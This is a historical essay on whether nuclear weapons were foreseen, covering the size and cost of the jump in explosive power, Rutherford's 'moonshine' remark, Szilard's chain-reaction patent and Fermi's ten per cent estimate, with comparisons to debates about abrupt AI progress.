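# Were nuclear weapons foreseen? Rutherford, Szilard, Fermi and the jump in explosive power

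## How large the jump in explosive power was

An atomic bomb draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms, whereas every earlier explosive drew on chemical reactions. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. It tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. Kilogram for kilogram, they were thousands of times more powerful than any chemical explosive, and they came less than seven years after the discovery of the nuclear reaction that powers them.

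Historians of physics care whether anyone foresaw this jump, and so do people arguing about AI, who want to know if a sudden leap would give any warning. The arguments about AI rely mostly on three stories. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called talk of atomic power "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same year and later tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, reportedly put the odds of a chain reaction at ten per cent.

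Whether these stories show that nuclear weapons were foreseen depends on what "foreseen" means. A physicist could believe that a nuclear explosive was possible without knowing how to make one. Someone who knew how could still think success unlikely, or likely but fifty years away. Someone right about all of that could be wildly wrong about the size of the explosion or the cost of the factories. Forecasts of possibility, method, likelihood, date, power and cost should therefore be judged separately. Power and cost come first here because nobody can assess those forecasts without knowing the actual figures.

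### The physics

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element it is. The number of neutrons can vary, and the variants are the element's isotopes. Mined uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only 0.7% of it is uranium-235. The two isotopes behave identically in chemistry, so they are very hard to separate. Separating them took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

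Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them, and even a slow one can enter. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two large pieces, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three new neutrons, called secondary neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If each fission sets off at least one more, the result is a chain reaction.

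Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over n generations, the rate of fission changes by a factor of k to the power n, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. A tiny difference in k is enough to change the outcome. Over ten thousand generations, the rate falls about 22,000-fold if k is 0.999 and rises about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001.

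Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium, and a bigger lump has less surface for its volume. A chain reaction can therefore sustain itself only if the lump has at least a certain mass, called the critical mass. A moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, raises k by slowing the neutrons down, since slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. This works in a reactor, but slow neutrons take too long for a bomb, where enough fissions must happen before the heat pushes the uranium apart.

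The dates that matter most are these:

- 1932: James Chadwick identifies the neutron.
- December 1938: Otto Hahn discovers fission in uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out the basic theory within weeks.
- March 1939: Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes evidence of secondary neutrons.
- December 1942: Fermi's team starts the first reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago.
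- July and August 1945: the test in New Mexico, then Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Szilard's idea of 1933 thus came five years before anyone knew of a reaction that could carry it out.

### Seven thousand years of progress

The usual figure for the size of the jump comes from *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for evidence about AI in the history of technology. The group calls a jump above an earlier trend a discontinuity, and measures it by how many years of progress at the old rate would produce the same gain. For explosives, it tracks the relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of mass of a given explosive, so TNT has a factor of 1.

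AI Impacts took its data from an online timeline of explosives and a table on Wikipedia. The data start in the year 800 with gunpowder, which has a factor of roughly 0.5, and end in 1942 with hexanitrobenzene, which has a factor of roughly 1.8, the highest AI Impacts could find before the bomb. Explosives therefore became 3.6 times stronger in 1,142 years. AI Impacts assumes that progress was exponential, which gives a growth rate of 0.11% a year, or a doubling about every 620 years.

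"Fat Man", the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, scores about 4,500. That is 2,500 times hexanitrobenzene, or a little over eleven doublings, and at 620 years each they come to about 7,000 years. With logarithms:

ln(4,500 / 1.8) ÷ [ln(1.8 / 0.5) / 1,142] ≈ 7.82 ÷ 0.00112 ≈ 7,000 years

How far can anyone trust a trend that hangs on two end points? Not very far, as a number. A curve of this kind fits any two points perfectly, and small changes to either one move the answer a lot. Gunpowder holds about 3 megajoules of energy per kilogram against 4.6 for TNT, which would justify a score of 0.65 in place of 0.5, and that change alone pushes the result to nearly 8,800 years. AI Impacts tried two other trends, a straight line and an exponential that leaves gunpowder out, and got more than 3,000 years either way. (A straight line through the end points above gives almost four million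 years, so the low figure presumably comes from leaving out gunpowder.)

It is much more certain that the jump was enormous than that the figure of 7,000 is right. To fit eleven doublings into one century, explosives would have had to double in strength every nine years. But Katja Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, so the jump is enormous however the earlier trend is drawn. The comparison also understates the bomb's advantage, because the 4,500 counts the weight of the whole weapon, including the casing, while the scores for chemical explosives count only the explosive.

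The 7,000 years only measure the size of the jump. Chemists continuing as before would not have reached Fat Man's power around the year 8900, because chemical bonds do not hold that much energy. The jump continued after 1945. Grace puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times TNT, a further thousandfold increase in fifteen years. That increase equals another 6,000 years of progress on the old trend.

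### Where the jump came from

A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts when it explodes (the electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms). A uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits, or roughly 20 million times as much. Because a TNT molecule and a uranium atom weigh nearly the same, the ratio is about the same per kilogram.

AI Impacts attributes the discontinuity in explosive power to the gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear sources. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) includes a table of energy stores in which hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel listed, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram. The next entry up is the radioactive decay of tritium, at about 584,000 megajoules per kilogram, and uranium fission releases about 80 million.

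A better source of energy does not always bring a sudden jump, though. Grace's counterexample is the jet-propelled car. Jets can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the speed record only just beat the old ones, and later ones kept improving. Grace thinks nuclear weapons could not have started out as weak as chemical bombs and improved in the same way, because there is no nuclear explosion at all below critical mass.

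The Davy Crockett, a later American nuclear weapon, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, less than some chemical explosions that armies have set off. But it was small enough for a few soldiers to handle, and per kilogram it released some hundreds of times as much energy as TNT. Fat Man released roughly one four-thousandth of the energy that its own weight of uranium would release if every nucleus split. The first bombs therefore wasted nearly all of fission's potential advantage over chemical explosives, but the remaining advantage was still a factor of 2,500.

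People who use the bomb as an analogy for AI often mean the chain reaction rather than the jump in explosive power, a distinction Grace's earlier post draws. A pile (an early name for a reactor, because the first was a stack of graphite and uranium) does very little as workers add material to it. Once it passes the critical point, the reaction runs away faster than anyone could have assembled the pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to leap ahead abruptly, has long used this image for an AI that improves itself. He returned to it in 2021, when he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued over how much warning a leap would give. Yudkowsky wrote that there was an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one.

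Grace argues that chain reactions and critical mass explain almost none of the jump, which equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Chemical explosives run on chain reactions too, but the nuclear reactions used in 1945 release far more energy at each step. Even if critical mass had not existed and nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over the less than seven years between the discovery of fission and the first test, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress in each of those years.

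This is slightly at odds with Grace's later post, which gives critical mass as half of the explanation. The two accounts are compatible if the energy gap explains the size of the jump and critical mass explains why no smaller steps came before it. Only the size is remarkable on a scale of centuries. So the bomb's record-breaking jump is not evidence that a self-improving AI would run away like a nuclear pile, which is the inference Grace warned against.

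### The cost of an explosion

Buyers of explosives care about price as well as energy per kilogram. AI Impacts also estimated the price of an explosion, in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT or its equivalent, and found no jump on this measure.

| Explosive | Date | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, cost of one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
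| Atomic bombs, average with development | 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned US arsenal of 3,000 weapons | 2013 plan | $400 |

The average spreads the Manhattan Project's cost, about $20 billion in 2014 dollars, over nine bombs, each as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. On these figures, excluding development costs, the first atomic bombs were somewhat more expensive than TNT for the same explosive power. Including those costs, they were about ten times more expensive.

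The evidence for the table's figures is weak, as AI Impacts admits. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off for the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew what his bomb had cost, and Sweeney answered "About $25 million." The count of nine bombs comes from a question-and-answer website that cites a specialist history. The price of TNT, 44 cents a pound, comes from a congressional hearing that AI Impacts dates to 1920, though the hearing concerned a 1918 bill. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so the correct figure for TNT is probably closer to $14,000 a ton. The ammonium nitrate figure uses the bottom of a price range, and the top would give nearly $9,000.

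Both corrections bring chemical explosives closer to the bomb's $16,800. Including casings, fuses and the other parts of a bomb would bring them closer still, since the chemical prices leave these out and Sweeney's figure presumably covers the whole weapon. TNT and one more atomic bomb seem to have cost about the same for a given explosive power. No long series of explosive prices exists, so nobody can compute a discontinuity in cost the way AI Impacts did for power.

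The tie matters because of a theory about when progress is smooth, which Grace (2015) describes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* In this theory, many possible projects get a little cheaper every year, and people take up each one as soon as it is barely worth doing, so none is suddenly a bargain when it arrives. A new technology can therefore be abruptly powerful only if it is also abruptly expensive. The atomic bomb seems to fit this pattern very well.

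Grace does not think nuclear weapons fit the theory, which requires people to consider a project each year and put it off until the price is right. Nobody had been doing that with nuclear weapons. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think they were possible. Once governments took the idea seriously, the United States spent a fortune on it almost immediately.

Her other post suggests that the bomb could have been much cheaper than the equivalent TNT from the start, but that the United States, being at war, paid extra to build it quickly. Ord's account of the Manhattan Project supports this. The project pursued every proposed method of separating uranium in parallel. Its uranium-235 bomb cost about three times as much as its plutonium bomb, and the uranium route yielded fewer weapons. Centrifuges, which the wartime teams abandoned, became about fifty times more efficient than the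 other methods after fairly minor postwar changes. If her explanation is right, the match with the price of TNT reflects American haste and is a poor basis for a law of progress.

### Which yardstick counts

Another weakness of cost per ton of TNT equivalent is that it leaves out delivery. A single aircraft can deliver an atomic bomb, while producing the same explosion with ordinary bombs takes a great many aircraft. Grace notes that the planes and crews appear to cost far more than the bombs. The jump might well reappear in a measure that included delivery.

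Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares weapons by their cost per death. A thesis on wartime bombing put this at about £5,000 for firebombing, which Christiano tentatively converted to $10,000. At 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb (a high figure for Nagasaki), two bombs would match firebombing if the whole effort cost $2 billion, which is close to what the Manhattan Project cost in the prices of the time. Christiano estimates that by 1950, when more than a hundred bombs were in stock, the atomic bomb was ten times cheaper. He concludes that nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to pull well ahead of conventional ones. That is very fast for a new weapon, but the advantage grew over several years rather than appearing all at once.

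One reader of the post objected that measuring in dollars and tons misses the real change. Conventional bombing had caused more destruction in total, but it took whole campaigns, while each atomic bombing took a single mission. He suggested measuring the time it takes to destroy a target. Another reader doubted that the bomb changed the balance of power so quickly. The United States had a monopoly from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but even in 1948 it had fewer than a hundred bombs and only slow aircraft to carry them.

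Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this again in writing in September 2021, with Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting. Christiano says the bomb was a more abrupt advance than almost any other technology, and he treats it as the limit of how abrupt AI progress could plausibly be. But he argues that the bomb still took years and tens of billions of dollars, and would have needed a few more of each to clearly improve destruction per dollar. He thinks it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

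Yudkowsky sarcastically asked whether Christiano would like to write off the atomic bomb too. He said somebody could surely find a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, particularly by measuring destruction relative to the whole industry's spending rather than per bomb. The complaint is fair, because nearly any jump will disappear if an analyst can search for a smooth measure after the event.

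Cotra gave the best reply to it in a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky. The measure has to be specified beforehand, by predicting smooth progress in whatever large numbers of people are working hard to improve. For aircraft, that means the cost per mile travelled, not the height flown, which hardly anyone was trying to increase before the Wright brothers. Earlier in the same discussion, Yudkowsky had said that he did not think atomic weapons had anything to do with how AI would develop.

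Cotra's rule fits explosives less well than it fits aircraft. Armies wanted more explosive power per kilogram because shells have to fit guns and aircraft have to lift bombs. Chemists had worked on the problem for generations and were making progress at a rate anyone could have plotted, yet power per kilogram rose 2,500-fold in three years.

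## Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction, 1933 to 1938

### Thirty years of speculation

The idea of atomic explosives was familiar long before anyone knew how to make them. By 1903 physicists knew that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, apparently without running down, so its atoms had to hold a great deal of energy. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, wrote that year that the earth was a storehouse of explosives "inconceivably more powerful than any we know of", which perhaps needed only a detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace such speculation over four decades, and Rutherford contributed to it early. In 1903 he joked that the right detonator might turn the whole planet into helium. A year later he wrote in his textbook, this time seriously, that anyone who could control the rate of radioactive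 decay would get an enormous amount of energy from a little matter.

H. G. Wells turned the idea into fiction in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, countries at war use atomic bombs, and Holsten, the scientist who makes them possible, has his breakthrough in 1933, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. In the spring of 1914, Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that controlling decay in this way "does not at present seem at all promising".

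The early writers' most accurate predictions were about explosive power. During the First World War, Soddy put the energy in a pound of matter at 150 tons of dynamite, a ratio of roughly 300,000 to one. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons said that radium held 2.5 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT. Both figures lie between Fat Man's ratio of 4,500 and the ratio of about 20 million that uranium would give if every nucleus split. Physicists could estimate the energy from the heat and radiation of radioactive materials, so neither man needed to know how a bomb would work.

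Those who predicted atomic energy were guessing about when it would arrive. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that it was inevitable and might come soon or in a century. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon, but people first reached the moon 24 years after the bomb.

Soddy had recognised almost at once that a radioactive atom breaks up without setting off its neighbours, whereas each molecule that breaks up in a chemical explosive sets off others. Badash and colleagues found nobody before Szilard who had seriously considered a way round this difficulty.

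### What Rutherford said at Leicester

Two discoveries made in 1932 at Rutherford's laboratory, the Cavendish in Cambridge, raised public hopes. Chadwick discovered the neutron, and John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium nuclei with protons from an accelerator they had built. Newspapers foresaw "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". On 11 September 1933 Rutherford reviewed the field at the British Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Leicester and made the "moonshine" remark that people still quote.

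Accounts of what Rutherford said differ. The next day's *Times*, quoted by the physics blog Backreaction in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that a single reaction might release far more energy than went into it, but that "on the average" nobody could hope to gain any. Anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* gives another wording, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing", and credits it to both *The Times* and the *New York Herald Tribune*. In the most cautious version, given by Badash and colleagues, Rutherford dismisses only those who expect to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

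Other reports left out these limits. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, called hopes of power from transmutation "the merest moonshine" without mentioning present means. News agency reports went further. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian two days after the speech, said experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hope of releasing nature's energy. The Otago Daily Times ran the same cable as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded".

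Rutherford probably did limit his claim. The cable is poor evidence that he didn't, since it also reported him as saying that the atom could be split into at least eighty constituents, apparently a muddled version of his remarks about the eighty-odd chemical elements. He gave a radio lecture on the same subject in October, and the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported that he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes". His argument at Leicester was also about one particular process and did not apply to any other.

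### Why the proton beam could not pay

Rutherford gave the figures in a lecture of January 1936, on the bicentenary of James Watt's birth. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts. A proton accelerated through a million volts carries one million, so a single hit returns seventeen times the energy spent on it. But only about one proton in a hundred million made a successful hit, and the experimenter had to accelerate them all:

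Energy in: 100,000,000 protons × 1 million electronvolts = 100 million million electronvolts

Energy out: 1 hit × 17 million electronvolts = 17 million electronvolts

The beam therefore used about six million times as much energy as it yielded. With protons of only 20,000 electronvolts, it would still have used more than 100,000 times as much as it yielded, even if they hit as often as the faster protons. In fact, they hit far less often.

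American scientists mostly agreed with Rutherford when the Associated Press asked them about his speech. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, a rival accelerator, was an exception. He was unsure of eventual success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Better aim would help, but it had to improve by a factor of several million.

Neutrons could hit nuclei more easily than charged particles could, because nuclei do not repel them. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome found that slow neutrons were especially good at transforming nuclei. But experimenters had to knock neutrons out of other nuclei, which also took energy. Rutherford told his 1936 audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" to produce them in quantity for little energy. Szilard had already applied for a patent on such a method, a chain reaction, in which the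 experimenter uses energy to produce only the first few neutrons.

### Did Rutherford believe it?

John Jenkin, a historian of science, thinks Rutherford was hiding his real opinion. According to Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy, dreaded the war that could follow, and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect.

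Some evidence supports this. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, Rutherford suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformation might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it, but Badash and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether Rutherford was voicing an intuition or making conversation. At a public meeting in 1916, Rutherford had already said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him.

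It is much harder to believe that Rutherford had a policy of concealment, since he aired his fear in public in the middle of a war. In private he could be more dismissive than he was at Leicester. In a letter that seems to date from about 1919, he told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to worry, since if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The letter is too early to show what he thought after Chadwick found the neutron. In the Watt lecture, which came after that discovery, he told the audience which particle to use and what problem remained, which would have been odd if he was trying to keep people away from the subject. His case against proton beams was also sound, so no hidden motive is needed to explain it. He seems to have been sure that the known methods would fail but unsure about neutrons.

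### The traffic light

Szilard had fled Germany in 1933 and was living in a London hotel. In his own account, *The Times*'s report of Rutherford's speech annoyed him. He was waiting to cross Southampton Row when it occurred to him that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. In the usual version of the story, which István Hargittai gives in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard had realised by the time he stepped off the kerb that a new kind of bomb might be possible.

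The only source for the scene is Szilard, in reminiscences published in 1968, after his death. He told the story twice, and the historian Lisa Jardine shows in *A Point of View* that the versions disagree. In one, he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read the newspaper. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks, in his room and on long walks, and the answer came in early October. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him from the lecture, though she calls this surmise. Later writers have added to the confusion. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him coming straight from Rutherford's lecture, and UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* places the crossing at the corner of High Holborn instead of Russell Square.

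Szilard recalled thinking of an element that neutrons would "split". In 1933 physicists used that word for any reaction that broke up a nucleus, including the one that Cockcroft and Walton had produced in lithium, so it need not have meant fission. His patent papers from 1934 and 1935 are a better guide to what he had in mind.

### The patent

Szilard first applied for a patent in March 1934. He later moved the chain reaction into a separate application, finished it in April 1935, and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Patent Office accepted it in 1936 but did not publish it until 1949, as GB630,726.

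The invention is a chain reaction that runs on neutrons or on any similar particle without a charge. That much was right, and nobody else had put it forward as a technology. The reactions that Szilard proposed were another matter. His main example needs a "double neutron", two neutrons bound together as one particle:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

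The double neutron from the second step starts the first step again. Physicists have never found a stable double neutron, so this chain could not have run. Even if one existed, the chain could not have exploded, because each round uses up one double neutron and makes only one. The multiplication factor is therefore 1 at best and falls below 1 as soon as any particle escapes. Each round would release only about 3.3 million electronvolts, a sixtieth of what a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

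Szilard also considered a reaction that could grow, in which a beryllium nucleus absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones. This reaction does happen, but it uses about 1.7 million electronvolts each time. The two neutrons released therefore have less energy between them than the one absorbed, and after a few steps none has enough to continue the chain.

Szilard came closest in a passage of his March 1934 application that does not appear in the granted patent. He thought ordinary neutrons alone could sustain a chain only in an element heavy enough to release energy when it broke apart, and he named uranium and thorium as examples. Uranium is the right answer, but he picked it partly because it gives off alpha particles, which is a bad reason because many elements that do so cannot sustain a chain reaction. Nothing in the passage suggests that he expected a uranium nucleus to break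 into two large pieces.

Szilard's defenders have two good arguments for giving him credit. First, his error about the energy of the beryllium reaction came from the best published masses of helium and beryllium, which implied that the reaction would release energy. Second, patent lawyers advise inventors to claim every variant they can think of, so a list of unlikely particles and elements is a normal precaution and need not mean that the inventor was confused. But a long list is bound to contain some correct guesses, and they are easy to pick out once the answer is known. In 1935 no physicist could have used the patent to build anything that worked.

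The papers contain no bomb design either, although Szilard had a bomb in mind. He wrote that if the reacting material exceeded a certain size, which he called a critical thickness, "I can produce an explosion". This is the principle of critical mass, which he described several years before anyone had a material to apply it to.

Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared such an explosion. Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that a patent was then the only way a scientist could control how others used his work. Szilard warned the British government of a small but real possibility of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Fat Man's factor of 4,500 fits this well, though the scale was the easier part to predict, as Soddy and Parsons had shown. Szilard's estimate of the likelihood is more interesting, because it was modest even though he believed in the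 idea more than anyone.

British physicists were cool towards Szilard. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and thought that his chain reactions would not work. Weart points out that they were right about the reactions he was then proposing.

### What other physicists had in 1934

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau reached the same idea within a year or so. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that with charged particles it seemed to be, but that if anybody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau did not publish this, but Ord notes that he mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who later helped persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible.

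The reaction Landau described was already taking place in Rome. In 1934 Fermi's team began bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and when they reached uranium they found several new kinds of radioactivity. Fermi thought he had probably made elements heavier than uranium. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, published a paper the same year suggesting that the uranium nuclei might instead be breaking into large pieces. She sent it to Fermi, who found it too speculative, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Ord adds that she had offered no proof and that few people took notice.

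Fermi nearly detected the fragments of split uranium nuclei himself. Uranium naturally emits alpha particles, and to keep them out of his detector he had wrapped his samples in aluminium foil, which also stopped the fragments. Emilio Segrè, who worked with him, later wrote that nobody could say whether the team would have understood the fragments if they had seen them. Teams in Berlin and Paris then spent years on the same puzzle. By 1938 chemists had tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products of uranium and had attributed ten of them to new heavy elements.

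By the end of 1934 Szilard and Landau had thought of the chain reaction, Noddack had suggested fission, and Fermi was splitting uranium without knowing it, but nobody connected the three. Szilard, short of money, spent the following years looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Weart reports that he had not quite reached uranium when he heard about fission. He had little reason to hurry, since several of the best laboratories in the world had studied uranium closely and reported nothing to suggest it would work. Hargittai writes that Szilard was later glad to have missed uranium, because an early success might have given Germany the bomb first.

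Meanwhile, eminent physicists were, if anything, growing more doubtful. A newspaper reported in December 1934 that Einstein had "spiked" hopes of atomic energy. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Frédéric Joliot-Curie was an exception. At the ceremony where he and his wife Irène received the 1935 Nobel Prize in chemistry for making elements artificially radioactive, he predicted that scientists would one day set off explosive nuclear chain reactions, though he did not say which reaction would do it.

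### One day or five years

People who warn about AI often tell the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a lesson about experts. As Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and others have told it, the greatest nuclear physicist alive said that something could not happen, and by the next day somebody had worked out how to do it.

The interval is doubtful, since Szilard gave it as several weeks in one of his own accounts. A more serious problem is that Szilard had worked out only that getting power from atoms was possible if a suitable element existed, and he did not know of one. The first published evidence that fission releases neutrons came in March 1939, five and a half years after Rutherford spoke in Leicester, and the first reactor ran nearly four years after that. Rutherford most likely said that nobody could get power from atoms with the means and knowledge of 1933, and that was still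 true after Szilard had his idea.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out these five years. It goes straight from the street crossing to Fermi's sceptical response, and adds that publishing would have informed Germany "and its new chancellor, Adolf Hitler". Hitler became chancellor in 1933, but the exchange with Fermi took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission. Omitting the years between makes it seem that Szilard had everything he needed from the start and that Fermi was dismissing a finished idea.

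A more telling footnote in the supplement concerns an argument that some people use to defend Fermi, and that he might have used himself: if such reactions were possible, the earth would have blown up already. Rutherford did use that argument, in his letter to Smithells. As the footnote objects, it fails because engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. Rutherford's calculation about proton beams doesn't have this flaw, but it covered only proton beams. Showing that every known method fails is very weak evidence about methods that nobody has thought of yet, and on that narrower point Russell's warning is fair.

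Not knowing about fission delayed progress far more than a lack of imagination did. By Ord's count, only Szilard and Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. Within about a week of hearing the news, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility.

By late 1938 even Szilard had stopped expecting a chain reaction. On 21 December, in the same month that Hahn discovered fission, he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. Five weeks later he cabled the Admiralty, asking it to disregard the letter.

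## Fermi's ten per cent and the insiders' estimates, 1939 to 1945

### What Fermi said

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist, while visiting him in Princeton. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he saw at once that fission might release neutrons. A heavy nucleus has more neutrons per proton than a medium-sized one, so the two pieces of a split uranium nucleus have too many and should emit some. If they emitted enough, uranium would be the element he had been looking for since 1933. He then spent a week or more in bed with a cold. By the time he recovered, Fermi, who had just moved from Italy to Columbia University in New York, had thought of the same thing and talked about it at a meeting in Washington.

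Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that fission very likely released neutrons, that this might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs, and that everyone should therefore keep quiet about it. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

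Fermi gave his ten per cent estimate around the end of January 1939, since Szilard says he next wrote to Joliot-Curie, and that letter is dated 2 February. Nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission. Fermi was estimating the chance that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow, not the chance of a bomb, which would need a good deal more.

It is unclear whether Fermi's ten per cent applied to the emission of neutrons alone or to the neutrons and the chain reaction together. His "of course" suggests that he thought a chain reaction would follow if there were neutrons. Yudkowsky quotes a version from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* in which Fermi says "of course perhaps", which makes the chain reaction a separate doubt. The transcript of Szilard's tape, in *America 1938 through November 1940*, has no "perhaps". Fermi's "Nuts!" may have been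 a response to Szilard's plea for secrecy, as Weart presents it, rather than a verdict on the physics.

Szilard recalled the exchange some twenty years later, and his accounts of the London street crossing were inconsistent, so we can't rely heavily on the exact words.

### How the story has changed

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that Fermi had been 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. That figure follows arithmetically from Fermi's ten per cent, but it presents an offhand answer, given before anyone had done the experiment, as a considered judgment. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said a year later that net power from fission, if it was possible at all, was fifty years off. He admitted that he had not kept the source, so the remark cannot be used as evidence. He had made the same claim from memory in a 2013 essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager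 is Even Worse*.

In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares follow Rabi's retort with the words "Fermi reconsidered." Szilard remembered no such moment and said the disagreement lasted from that day on. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The supplement also calls Fermi a sceptic almost until his reactor ran.

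Other accounts of early 1939 show Fermi taking the idea seriously. According to Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Trip to America*, Fermi raised the possibility that fission released neutrons in conversation with Bohr that January. Herbert Anderson, who worked with him at Columbia, recalls in an account published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that Fermi covered a blackboard with experiments to do, the most important of which was to make sure that neutrons came out. On 24 February a science news agency quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present.

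In March George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, wrote to the US Navy to introduce Fermi. Pegram thought the odds were against a uranium explosive but that nobody should disregard the bare possibility. Henry Smyth, who wrote the official American history of the project, reports in the chapter *Statement Of The Problem* that Fermi then described both a controlled reaction and an explosive one to the Navy, and cautioned it about the data.

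Fermi's critics have better evidence from the months that followed. In July 1939 Szilard urged him to stop measuring and start assembling enough graphite and uranium for a chain reaction, and found him "very cool". By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between that June and the following spring. While Fermi waited for government money to buy graphite, he took up cosmic rays. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that Fermi did not believe in the bomb until about 1941. When Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, visited Fermi that spring, he found him interested only in whether a reactor would work.

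### Counting the neutrons

In March 1939, Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia and Joliot-Curie's group in Paris found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which Weart says made a chain reaction look "only barely possible". In April the Paris group published a figure of between three and four. The true value is about 2.5.

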